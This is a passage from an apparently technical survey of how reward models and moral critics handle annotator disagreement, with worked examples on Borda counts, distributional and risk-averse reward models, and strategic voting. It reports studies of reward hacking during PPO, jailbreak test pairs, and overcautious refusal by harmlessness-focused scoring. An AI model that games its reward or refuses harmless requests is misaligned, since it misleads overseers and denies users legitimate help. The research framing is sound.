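None of these rules measures how bad an act is, because they all start from how many people object. The share rule can penalise the less harmful of two acts more heavily. Suppose everyone condemns a rude remark, and 40% of people condemn a shortcut that could injure someone. The penalty $1-p$ is 1 for the remark and 0.4 for the shortcut. If the developer also has a severity $s$ for each act, say 1 for the remark and 10 for the shortcut, multiplying the penalty by $s$ gives 1 and 4, so the shortcut receives the larger penalty.

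The same confusion appears when penalties add up. Under the share rule, ten acts that 10% of people condemn bring an agent the same total penalty as one act that everyone condemns. This may be reasonable if all of them are minor discourtesies, but it would be a poor rule if the act everyone condemns is a killing.

Hendrycks and colleagues did record severity in their games, on a scale from 1 to 3. Lying and trespassing are 1, theft and injury are 2, and killing a person is 3. Their critic ignores the scale and applies the same ban to everything it flags. They also tried a critic trained on the part of ETHICS in which workers had ranked pairs of scenarios by how pleasant they were. It learned a score $U$ by minimising

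$$-\log\sigma\bigl(U(s_1)-U(s_2)\bigr),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where $s_1$ is the more pleasant scenario. With this critic, total harm was higher than with the ordinary one (2.44 against 1.90), but the contribution of the gravest acts fell from 0.054 to 0.040 per episode. That is a drop of about 26%; the paper gives 34%, which is closer to the difference as a share of the lower figure. The result suggests that rankings capture something about severity that yes-or-no labels miss. It rests on very rare events, however, and on a critic that distinguished immoral actions from harmless ones only 59% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary critic.

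The Scruples Dilemmas apply the same idea to ethics directly, since workers chose the less ethical of two actions. Their vote counts also carry more information than a single ranking. If $s_a$ and $s_b$ are severity scores, a common model of such choices is

$$P(a\text{ judged worse than }b)=\sigma(s_a-s_b).$$

A 3 to 2 vote then implies a difference of about 0.41, and a 4 to 1 vote implies 1.39. Training on the majority choice alone would treat both pairs as equally clear.

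These scores have no zero point. Adding 5 to every $s$ leaves all the predictions unchanged, so the rankings can't show which acts are acceptable. Fraser and colleagues give an example from Delphi, which rates running over one person to save four as more acceptable than running over four to save one. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their consequences, and a deontologist, who judges them by rules, would probably agree with that order. But the deontologist would call both acts wrong, while the utilitarian would permit the first. Approval shares supply the missing zero point, which is a reason to train a critic on them as well as on rankings.

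Rankings are also a weak guide to how much worse one act is than another. All five workers would presumably judge murder worse than a rude remark and worse than a theft, so the two votes would look identical. The difference in scores reflects how consistently people order two acts, not how much more harmful one is. Each action also appears in at most two of the Dilemmas, so the critic's estimate of its severity depends largely on similar wording elsewhere. This can fail, as when the critic trained on ETHICS rankings scored winning \$100,000 as more pleasant than winning \$101,000, and the death of everyone on Earth as less unpleasant than being in a severe car accident.

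People may agree less about severity than about whether something is wrong. Crowd workers matched the games' official good-or-bad label 67% of the time, but they matched the full official description, including who was affected and how severely, only 24% of the time. Ammanabrolu and colleagues then dropped severity from their measure of harm. Two annotators trained on the games' framework had agreed on the full description in 95% of 42 situations, so most of the consistency seems to come from the framework.

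Even with reliable severity scores, the developer would have to decide how much to penalize an agent for each level of severity. Hendrycks and colleagues score a killing as 3 and a theft as 2, and note that someone might prefer to weight acts as bad as murder 100 times as heavily as theft. An agent trained with the scores of 3 and 2 could treat two thefts as worse than one killing. Votes and rankings can establish that people consider killing worse than theft, but the developer still has to choose how many times larger its penalty should be.

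## Evidence on whether keeping disagreement makes reward models safer

The most direct way to compare the two kinds of critic would be to train two agents in the same environment, one with a critic that predicts how votes divide and the other with a critic trained on majority labels from the same votes, and then have new people judge what each agent did. None of the studies described here did this, so the evidence is indirect. Most of it comes from chatbot reward models, which learn from people's choices between two responses.

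A direct test would also have to check individual episodes as well as averages. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) compares four ways of training ethical behaviour on three dilemmas in Craftax, a game environment for reinforcement learning. The four methods had indistinguishable trade-offs between average reward and average violations, but only one stayed within its violation limit in practically every episode, with no loss of average reward. Its objective is non-compensatory, so task reward can't make up for a violation. Two moral critics could likewise produce the same average harm while one of them allowed occasional very bad episodes. The study doesn't use vote distributions, so it isn't evidence for either critic.

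### Hidden context and the Borda count

Reward models usually learn from comparisons through the Bradley–Terry model, the formula used earlier for severity scores, which here gives each response $a$ a score $r_a$. Training adjusts these scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, examine what a reward model's scores mean when annotators' choices depend on hidden context, which is anything that affects an annotator's judgment but is missing from the model's input, such as who the annotator is or how she read the instructions. For example, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom have high incomes. The high-income customers prefer answers that don't discuss the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns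 to leave it out. This slightly improves the answers for most customers but deprives the rest of information they need to afford college.

They prove that ordinary preference learning ranks responses by their Borda count, a quantity from voting theory. Let $p(a,b)$ be the share of people who prefer $a$ to $b$, and count a response as tying with itself. The Borda count is its average share of the vote against all the responses in the set $\mathcal A$:

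$$\text{BC}(a)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal A|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal A}p(a,b).$$

The table adapts an example from their proofs. The numbers under each group show how much its members value each response.

| Response | 60% of people | 30% of people | 10% of people | Average value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 0.57 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.33 |

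A beats both B and C with 60% of the vote, and its average value is more than twice that of B. But B beats C with 90% of the vote, which raises its Borda count above A's, so the reward model scores B highest. Without C in the data, A would rank above B, with a Borda count of 0.55 to B's 0.45. The ranking of two responses can therefore depend on which other responses annotators compared.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair and a model that can assign any score to any response. It applies whether training uses each vote separately or the vote shares as soft labels, since both have the same average loss. If majority labels replace each share with 1 or 0, the same proof, with a small penalty to keep the scores finite, implies that the model ranks responses by how many pairwise majorities they win (Copeland's rule). A wins two, B wins one and C wins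 none, so A comes first.

Keeping the split therefore changes the ranking here, but not clearly for the better. Switching from majority to soft labels moves the top rank from the response with the highest average value to the one that leaves fewer people with nothing, which a cautious developer might prefer. In the Pell Grant example, which has only two answers, both methods favour leaving the grant out.

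Ordinary preference learning correctly ranks responses by their average value when hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every response. Careless or inconsistent annotators might produce such noise. People with different values usually don't, because they disagree about some responses and agree about others.

No method can always recover average values from comparisons. Suppose that half of people gain 3 from a response, compared with an alternative, and the other half lose 1. In a second population, half gain 1 and half lose 3. The vote is evenly split in both populations, but the average effect is a gain of 1 in the first and a loss of 1 in the second. Even if a reward model predicts the split perfectly, a developer can't use that prediction to determine which population the model is serving.

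### Two models of a score distribution

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose predicting a distribution of scores for each response, which they call distributional preference learning. Their mean-and-variance model outputs an average $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for a normal distribution. When an annotator prefers $a$ to $b$, its loss is

$$-\log\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}}\right),$$

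where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. If the averages differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 1, the model expects 76% of people to prefer $a$. If both standard deviations are 3, it expects 59%. When the actual vote is 60 to 40, the average loss is 0.736 with the small spread and 0.673 with the large one, so training favours the large spread.

Their categorical model instead divides the range of scores into ten evenly spaced values $u_1,\dots,u_{10}$ and assigns a probability to each. Its loss is

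$$-\log\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\hat p(u_i\mid a)\,\hat p(u_j\mid b)\,w_{ij},$$

where $w_{ij}$ is 1 if $u_i$ is higher than $u_j$, 0 if it is lower and ½ if they are equal. The double sum is the probability that a score drawn for $a$ exceeds one drawn for $b$. The categorical model can represent two separate camps, one that rates a response highly and one that rates it badly, while a normal distribution has a single peak.

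Both models learn from comparisons rather than individual scores, so they estimate the spread of a response's scores by combining comparisons. In the three-response example, A wins 60% of the vote against both B and C, even though B nearly always beats C. If each response had a single score, A should do noticeably worse against B than against C. A large spread for A explains the pattern, because a response that people either love or dislike wins about as often against a good response as against a mediocre one.

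The spread is meant to measure disagreement or other hidden context, and it wouldn't disappear with unlimited data. The researchers also derive a summary for a whole dataset,

$$r^2=\frac{\text{Var}[\mu]}{\text{Var}[\mu]+\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]},$$

which is the fraction of variation in scores that the text of the response explains. A low value suggests that something missing from the input has a large effect.

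### Scoring harmful responses

To test the method, Siththaranjan and colleagues used Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. Annotators had chosen the more helpful response in one half of the data and the more harmless response in the other. Most prompts in the harmlessness half were attempts to provoke bad behaviour, so a model could often predict the goal from the prompt. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite goal. When GPT-3.5 labelled by the original goal, it agreed with the human choice 63% of the time.

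They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, an open language model, on these labels, then scored 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Each pair contained one safe and one harmful response. The table shows how often each reward model scored the harmful response higher, and how often it agreed with annotators about helpfulness on a separate test set.

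| Reward model | Training labels | Score used | Harmful response preferred | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | Single score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | Single score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance | Both | Mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance | Both | 0.01 quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
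| Categorical | Both | Mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical | Both | 0.01 quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a distribution didn't by itself make the reward model safer. When the researchers scored responses by the mean, both distributional models preferred the harmful response more often than the standard model did. The improvement came from risk aversion, meaning that they scored each response by the 0.01 quantile of its predicted distribution. For a normal distribution, this quantile is $\mu-2.33\sigma$. A harmful response with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5 would score −1.5, below a refusal with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, which would score −0.2.

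This kind of risk aversion requires a distributional model, because a standard model has no spread to subtract. The method also doesn't require knowing which goal lay behind each label. That would be useful for moral votes, where nobody records whether an annotator was thinking of a broken promise or a missed night's sleep.

Of the 187 pairs, the standard model preferred the harmful response in 47, the risk-averse mean-and-variance model in 38 and the risk-averse categorical model in 25. If we treat the results as independent samples, the drop from 47 to 38 is about one standard error and could easily be chance, while the drop from 47 to 25 is nearly three standard errors. The increases under mean scoring could also be chance, so the data show no benefit from predicting a distribution alone, but no clear harm either.

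Both models did detect the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. For the mean-and-variance model, $r^2$ was 0.89 on the helpfulness labels and 0.77 on the harmlessness labels, but only 0.53 on the two sets combined. The corresponding values for the categorical model were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41.

The experiment differs from a test of moral critics in two ways. The conflict was between two labelling instructions, each of which supplied half of the labels, while a moral minority may be much smaller and may not object for a consistent reason. The researchers also measured only which of two existing responses a reward model scored higher. They did not train a chatbot on these scores, and such training would favour new responses that exploit the reward model's errors.

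### What comparisons can't reveal about variance

A model can explain a 60 to 40 vote equally well with an average difference of 0.36 and standard deviations of 1, or an average difference of 1.07 and standard deviations of 3. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove that multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number, or adding a constant to all the means, leaves every predicted preference unchanged. More comparisons therefore can't determine how large the variance is.

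This result doesn't undermine the jailbreak test, because multiplying every mean and standard deviation by 3 also triples every quantile and leaves the ranking of responses unchanged. The unknown scale does matter when a developer adds the score to a task reward or compares it with a fixed threshold, as a moral critic usually requires.

A more serious problem arises when each prompt has only two responses. Their comparison depends on the sum $\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2$, so even with a known scale, you can't tell from it which response is contested. The model has to infer that from similar responses elsewhere in the data, and if it infers wrongly, a risk-averse score will penalize the wrong response.

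Fang and colleagues fix the scale with two anchors. These are thresholds $\tau_1<\tau_2$ that divide responses into bad, ordinary and good. If $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the probabilities that a response exceeds each threshold, and $z_k=\Phi^{-1}(q_k)$, then

$$\sigma=\frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2},\qquad \mu=\tau_1+\sigma z_1.$$

Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. If 84% of people put a response above the lower threshold and 50% put it above the upper one, its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is about 1. If only 69% put it above the lower threshold, the mean would still be 1 but the standard deviation would be about 2.

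Verdicts on the Scruples Anecdotes give only one threshold, between blaming and not blaming the author. The share of people who blame the author can't distinguish an act that everyone finds slightly troubling from one that divides people sharply. A second question, such as whether the act was seriously wrong, would help separate the two if judgments are roughly normally distributed.

The study's anchors came from machines instead of people. The researchers scored each response with either Skywork, an existing reward model, or a DeepSeek language model acting as a judge, and set the thresholds at quantiles of those scores, so each response received one fixed label per threshold. The proof assumes that the anchors reflect the same variation that divides annotators, but a fixed label contains no disagreement. The learned variance probably combines real disagreement, which the vote shares supply,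 with the model's uncertainty about the label the machine would assign.

### Soft and majority labels in a trained chatbot

Fang and colleagues also provide the closest available comparison to the missing direct test, because they used several kinds of reward model to train a small language model, Llama 3.2 1B, with the standard reinforcement learning algorithm PPO. One reward model was a Bradley–Terry model trained on vote shares, and another was the same model trained on majority labels. A third predicted a mean and variance from comparisons alone, and the rest added anchors. A larger reward model, UltraRM-13B, then scored the trained chatbots' answers to 500 new prompts as a substitute for human judgment.

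The three models without anchors did about equally well at picking the best of several existing answers. Under PPO, the chatbots trained with majority labels and with the plain mean-and-variance model soon got worse, which the researchers attribute to reward hacking. They don't report the same rapid decline for the vote-share model. The chatbots trained with anchored models performed well throughout.

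Soft labels may help because they keep rewards close together when people disagree. In this kind of training, a coefficient $\beta$ penalizes the chatbot for moving away from its starting behaviour. If it starts out equally likely to give either of two responses, the best trade-off between reward and penalty makes their odds

$$\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)}=e^{(r_a-r_b)/\beta}.$$

For a 60 to 40 vote, soft labels train the reward model to score the more popular response $\log(0.6/0.4)=0.41$ higher than the other. With $\beta=1$, the chatbot then gives the more popular response 60% of the time. Majority labels push the difference in scores upwards without limit. If the reward model reached 99% confidence, the chatbot would give that response 99% of the time at the same $\beta$. But with $\beta=0.1$, even the chatbot trained with soft labels gives it 98% of the time, so accurate vote shares in the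 reward don't guarantee that the chatbot's behaviour reflects them.

The PPO result favours keeping disagreement, but it comes from one experiment on one dataset, in which a reward model judged general quality, so it isn't direct evidence about harm. The plain mean-and-variance model failed, which repeats the earlier pattern in which predicting a spread gave no protection by itself. Its predicted means and standard deviations were strongly correlated, so the standard deviations added little information. Anchors weakened the correlation, and scoring by lower quantiles then improved the choice among existing answers.

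Some of the anchored models' advantage may have come from the machine judges' knowledge, since none of the three comparison models received the anchor labels. A Bradley–Terry model that learned from the same labels without predicting variance would be a fairer comparison.

Soft labels alone had mixed effects on existing benchmarks. A 3-billion-parameter reward model trained on MultiPref, a dataset with several human preferences per pair of responses, reached 75.9% accuracy on RewardBench with majority labels and 71.7% with soft labels. On a second benchmark, PPE, it reached 57.1% with majority labels and 59.3% with soft labels. With HelpSteer3, another multi-annotator dataset, soft labels did slightly better on both benchmarks. An ordinary benchmark score would therefore have been a poor guide to which reward model would hold up during PPO.

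### Reward functions that vote like annotators

A developer can also represent disagreement with several reward functions, each with its own consistent ranking. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, give each function $r_j$ a weight $\alpha_j$ and treat the group as an electorate. The predicted share of people who prefer $a$ to $b$ is the total weight of the functions that score $a$ higher:

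$$\hat p(a,b)=\sum_j\alpha_j\,\mathbf 1[r_j(a)>r_j(b)].$$

The group is pairwise calibrated to within $\varepsilon$ if the average squared difference between this share and the true share is at most $\varepsilon$. The number of functions needed provably grows only in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$, however many people there are. Finding a perfectly calibrated group is computationally intractable in general, so the method builds a group one function at a time. It fits the first function to the vote shares and each new one to the remaining errors, and adjusts all the weights after every addition.

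The experiments tested groups of up to eight functions, built from Llama 3 8B, on four datasets averaging 3.5 to 10 judgments per pair. One dataset used model-based scores instead of human annotators. Groups of two to four functions matched the vote shares more closely than a single function that always picked the majority's choice could. Improvements tapered off at around six functions.

That comparison is easier to win than it sounds. Two reward functions with opposite rankings and equal weights predict 50% for every pair. When 60% of people prefer one response, their squared error is 0.01, while a single function that sides with the majority predicts 100% and has an error of 0.16. Predicting 50% has the lower error whenever the majority is smaller than 75%, and the average majority was 63% on MultiPref and 74% on HelpSteer2. A single Bradley–Terry model that outputs probabilities would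 have been a harder baseline to beat.

The study measures disagreement among annotators. To check that its reward functions differed, the researchers had each one rank 100 responses to each of 50 prompts, and found that the rankings were distinct. They didn't train a chatbot on any of the functions or test whether the functions as a group rejected harmful responses.

Representing disagreement faithfully could be a safety problem. One proposed use is to train a separate chatbot on each reward function and pick one at random for each request, with probabilities given by the functions' weights. If functions with a combined weight of 5% reward a dangerous action, about one request in twenty would go to a chatbot trained to favour it.

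Halpern and colleagues prove that a developer can remove outlying functions without losing too much calibration. They count a function as an outlier if its rate of disagreement with a random annotator exceeds $\beta$ times the best possible function's rate, plus a margin. On MultiPref, even the best function would disagree at least 37% of the time. With $\beta=3$, the threshold is above 100%, so nothing counts as an outlier. With $\beta=2$, the proof allows all of the weight to belong to outliers. The guarantee therefore helps little where people are most divided, and a developer would still need explicit limits on what any function may reward.

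### Predicted spread and repeated human ratings

Few studies check whether a reward model's predicted spread matches the spread of human judgments of the same response. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison with a model that can produce a distribution of any shape. A frozen language model encodes the prompt and response. A small network then starts from random noise and removes it in steps, as image generators do, until a reward remains. Repeating this 32 times gives 32 possible rewards.

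The comparison data contain several ratings of each response on a scale from 0 to 4. Raters often disagreed substantially, and their helpfulness ratings differed by at least two points on 43% of responses. The table compares the diffusion model with a baseline that predicts the same overall distribution of ratings for every response. Lower distances are better.

| Rating | Measure of distance | Diffusion model | Same distribution for every response |
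|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Wasserstein | 0.804 | 1.030 |
| Helpfulness | Jensen–Shannon | 0.215 | 0.231 |
| Helpfulness | L1 | 0.907 | 1.012 |
| Correctness | Wasserstein | 0.846 | 1.019 |
| Correctness | Jensen–Shannon | 0.251 | 0.224 |
| Correctness | L1 | 1.006 | 0.994 |

The Wasserstein distance accounts for how far apart ratings are, so it penalizes a prediction of 3 less than a prediction of 0 when the actual rating is 4. The other two measures compare the probability of each rating separately. The diffusion model did better than the fixed distribution on all three measures for helpfulness, but worse on two of them for correctness. This suggests that it predicted roughly how good a response was more reliably than how the ratings would divide.

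The model's predictions also split into separate groups more often when people disagreed. They split for 63% of responses that received both low and high helpfulness ratings, and for 38% of those whose ratings were within one point of each other. An agent that consulted a person whenever the prediction split would therefore interrupt for more than a third of the responses on which people broadly agreed.

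The spread probably includes model uncertainty as well, because the diffusion model learned from one set of scores per response and could learn variation only from similar responses with different scores. When Wang and colleagues excluded the 30% of choices about which the model was least certain, its accuracy at picking the most harmless response rose from 61.2% to 68.2%. The benchmark treats one answer as correct, so this gain shows that the spread helped identify the model's mistakes.

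On these tests, using the spread as a penalty helped much less than using it to decide when the model should withhold a decision. Subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from the average reward improved the choice of harmless responses by 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points and the choice of helpful ones by 0.3 to 0.4. If the model withholds decisions, however, someone still has to handle the cases it skips.

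The team also trained an 8-billion-parameter chatbot with the diffusion model as its reward. The chatbot scored 74.8 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality, compared with 73.6 and 71.5 for chatbots trained with two ordinary reward models. For such training, Wang and colleagues describe using the average of the samples as the reward, which discards their spread. The result therefore supports the diffusion model as a scorer of quality but doesn't test whether knowing about disagreement helps.

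People may also disagree less about harm than about helpfulness. In MultiPref, annotators were fully consistent on 87% of harmlessness comparisons, but they preferred opposite answers in 43% of helpfulness comparisons. Many of the harmlessness comparisons may have been between two harmless answers, so the 87% figure doesn't show that people agree about hard cases. Still, it suggests that a test of distributional critics needs actions people disagree about, since a distributional critic and a majority-label critic would behave almost identically on the rest.

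### Penalties for model uncertainty

Other researchers try to prevent reward hacking by penalizing responses that the reward model can't assess reliably. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing such methods, cites more than half a dozen studies that lower or discard uncertain rewards during chatbot training. Hahami and colleagues' pessimistic reward has the same purpose. These methods target model uncertainty, so their success wouldn't show that preserving disagreement is useful.

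The most common approach is to train several reward models or output layers and measure how much their scores differ. If $r$ is the average score and $u$ the standard deviation across models, the plausible range is from $r-\beta u$ to $r+\beta u$, where $\beta$ sets its width. *RewardUQ* counts a preference as confident when the ranges for the two responses don't overlap. In its experiments, the language model's size and initialisation affected performance most. Most earlier studies started from general-purpose models, and the results suggest many would have done better with one already tuned for reward modelling.

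The evaluation treats each recorded preference as the correct answer, so it can penalize an accurate reward model on contested pairs. Suppose a model has learned exactly that 60% of people prefer one response. Its ranges are narrow and don't overlap, so its preference counts as confident. If the recorded annotator belonged to the other 40%, the evaluation marks the model as confidently wrong. A developer who used this evaluation to choose a method might pick one that treats disagreement as ignorance.

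*RewardUQ* evaluates reward models and their uncertainty estimates. The studies it draws on each used a single method and mostly examined the chatbot after training. Researchers rarely check in the same experiment both whether the uncertainty they penalize is accurate and whether the trained system behaves better.

### What caution costs

A reward model can avoid harmful responses by ignoring helpfulness. In the jailbreak test, the model trained only on harmlessness preferred the harmful response in just 3.7% of pairs, but it judged helpfulness no better than chance. The risk-averse models avoided this problem, keeping an accuracy of about 66% on helpfulness. But the helpfulness test doesn't measure every form of overcaution. A chatbot trained on the 0.01 quantile might refuse harmless questions that merely sound dangerous, and only training one would show whether it does.

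Risk aversion can also hurt the people it seems designed to protect. In the Pell Grant example, suppose that mentioning the grant has a value of 10 for the 20% of students who need it and −1 for everyone else, whose time it wastes. The average effect is a gain of 1.2. But the 0.01 quantile is −1, compared with 0 for leaving the grant out, so a risk-averse reward model ranks the response without it higher, as a majority vote would. Penalizing spread protects a minority from responses that would harm them, but not from the absence of responses that would help them.

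The 0.01 quantile worked in the jailbreak test partly because half of the training labels were based on which response was more harmless. With moral votes, it would give any 1% of annotators a veto, and some of them may not hold a stable opinion. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined annotators who judged harm inconsistently. With the small panels typical of chatbot training, removing the most inconsistent people raised the average harm rating and reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Demographic and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency, so a developer couldn't screen for it in advance. The study leaves open whether removing these people would improve a reward model.

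This result is a problem for both kinds of critic. A few unreliable annotators can flip the label a single-verdict critic receives, and a risk-averse distributional critic can wrongly treat their inconsistency as a moral objection.

Halpern and colleagues discuss a related drawback for chatbots. They think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than reproducing the public's division on highly contested questions. They also warn that refusing too often makes the system less useful, and that an apparently neutral answer can contain a hidden slant. An agent in the middle of a task may not have a neutral option. The man in the airport story could either drive or stay in bed, and both choices affected his friend.

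### Strategic voting

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that ranking by Borda count gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. Suppose that three annotators rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and two rank them B, A, C. A wins if everyone answers honestly, but the two who favour B can make it win by pretending that C is better than A.

| Response | Borda count with honest votes | Borda count after the two misreport |
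|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| B | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| C | 0.17 | 0.30 |

The two annotators' false votes move B from second place to first, even though nobody has changed their mind about A and B. Majority labels would resist this tactic, because A would still beat each of the others by three votes to two. Keeping the full vote shares gives the two annotators their influence. Other tactics can work against majority rules, so majority labels have this advantage only in some cases.

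Dishonest votes can also distort a critic that predicts verdicts on single actions. An annotator who finds an action acceptable but wants the agent to do something else can vote to condemn it. With ten annotators and a reward equal to the approval share, one dishonest vote lowers the reward by 0.1, whereas it usually wouldn't change a majority verdict. If the reward is the lower quantile at a level of 0.1, a single vote against an action that the other nine accept reduces its reward from 1 to 0. More cautious scoring therefore increases what a dishonest voter can gain.

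These figures apply directly only if the agent uses the recorded votes. A trained critic generalises from many stories, so one dishonest vote would have little effect, and a group would have to vote the same way on many similar actions to change the critic's output. The forum users whose verdicts Scruples collects were answering strangers' questions and had little reason to vote dishonestly. Users would have a stronger motive if they knew that their verdicts would set an agent's reward, especially if they expected to gain or lose from its actions.
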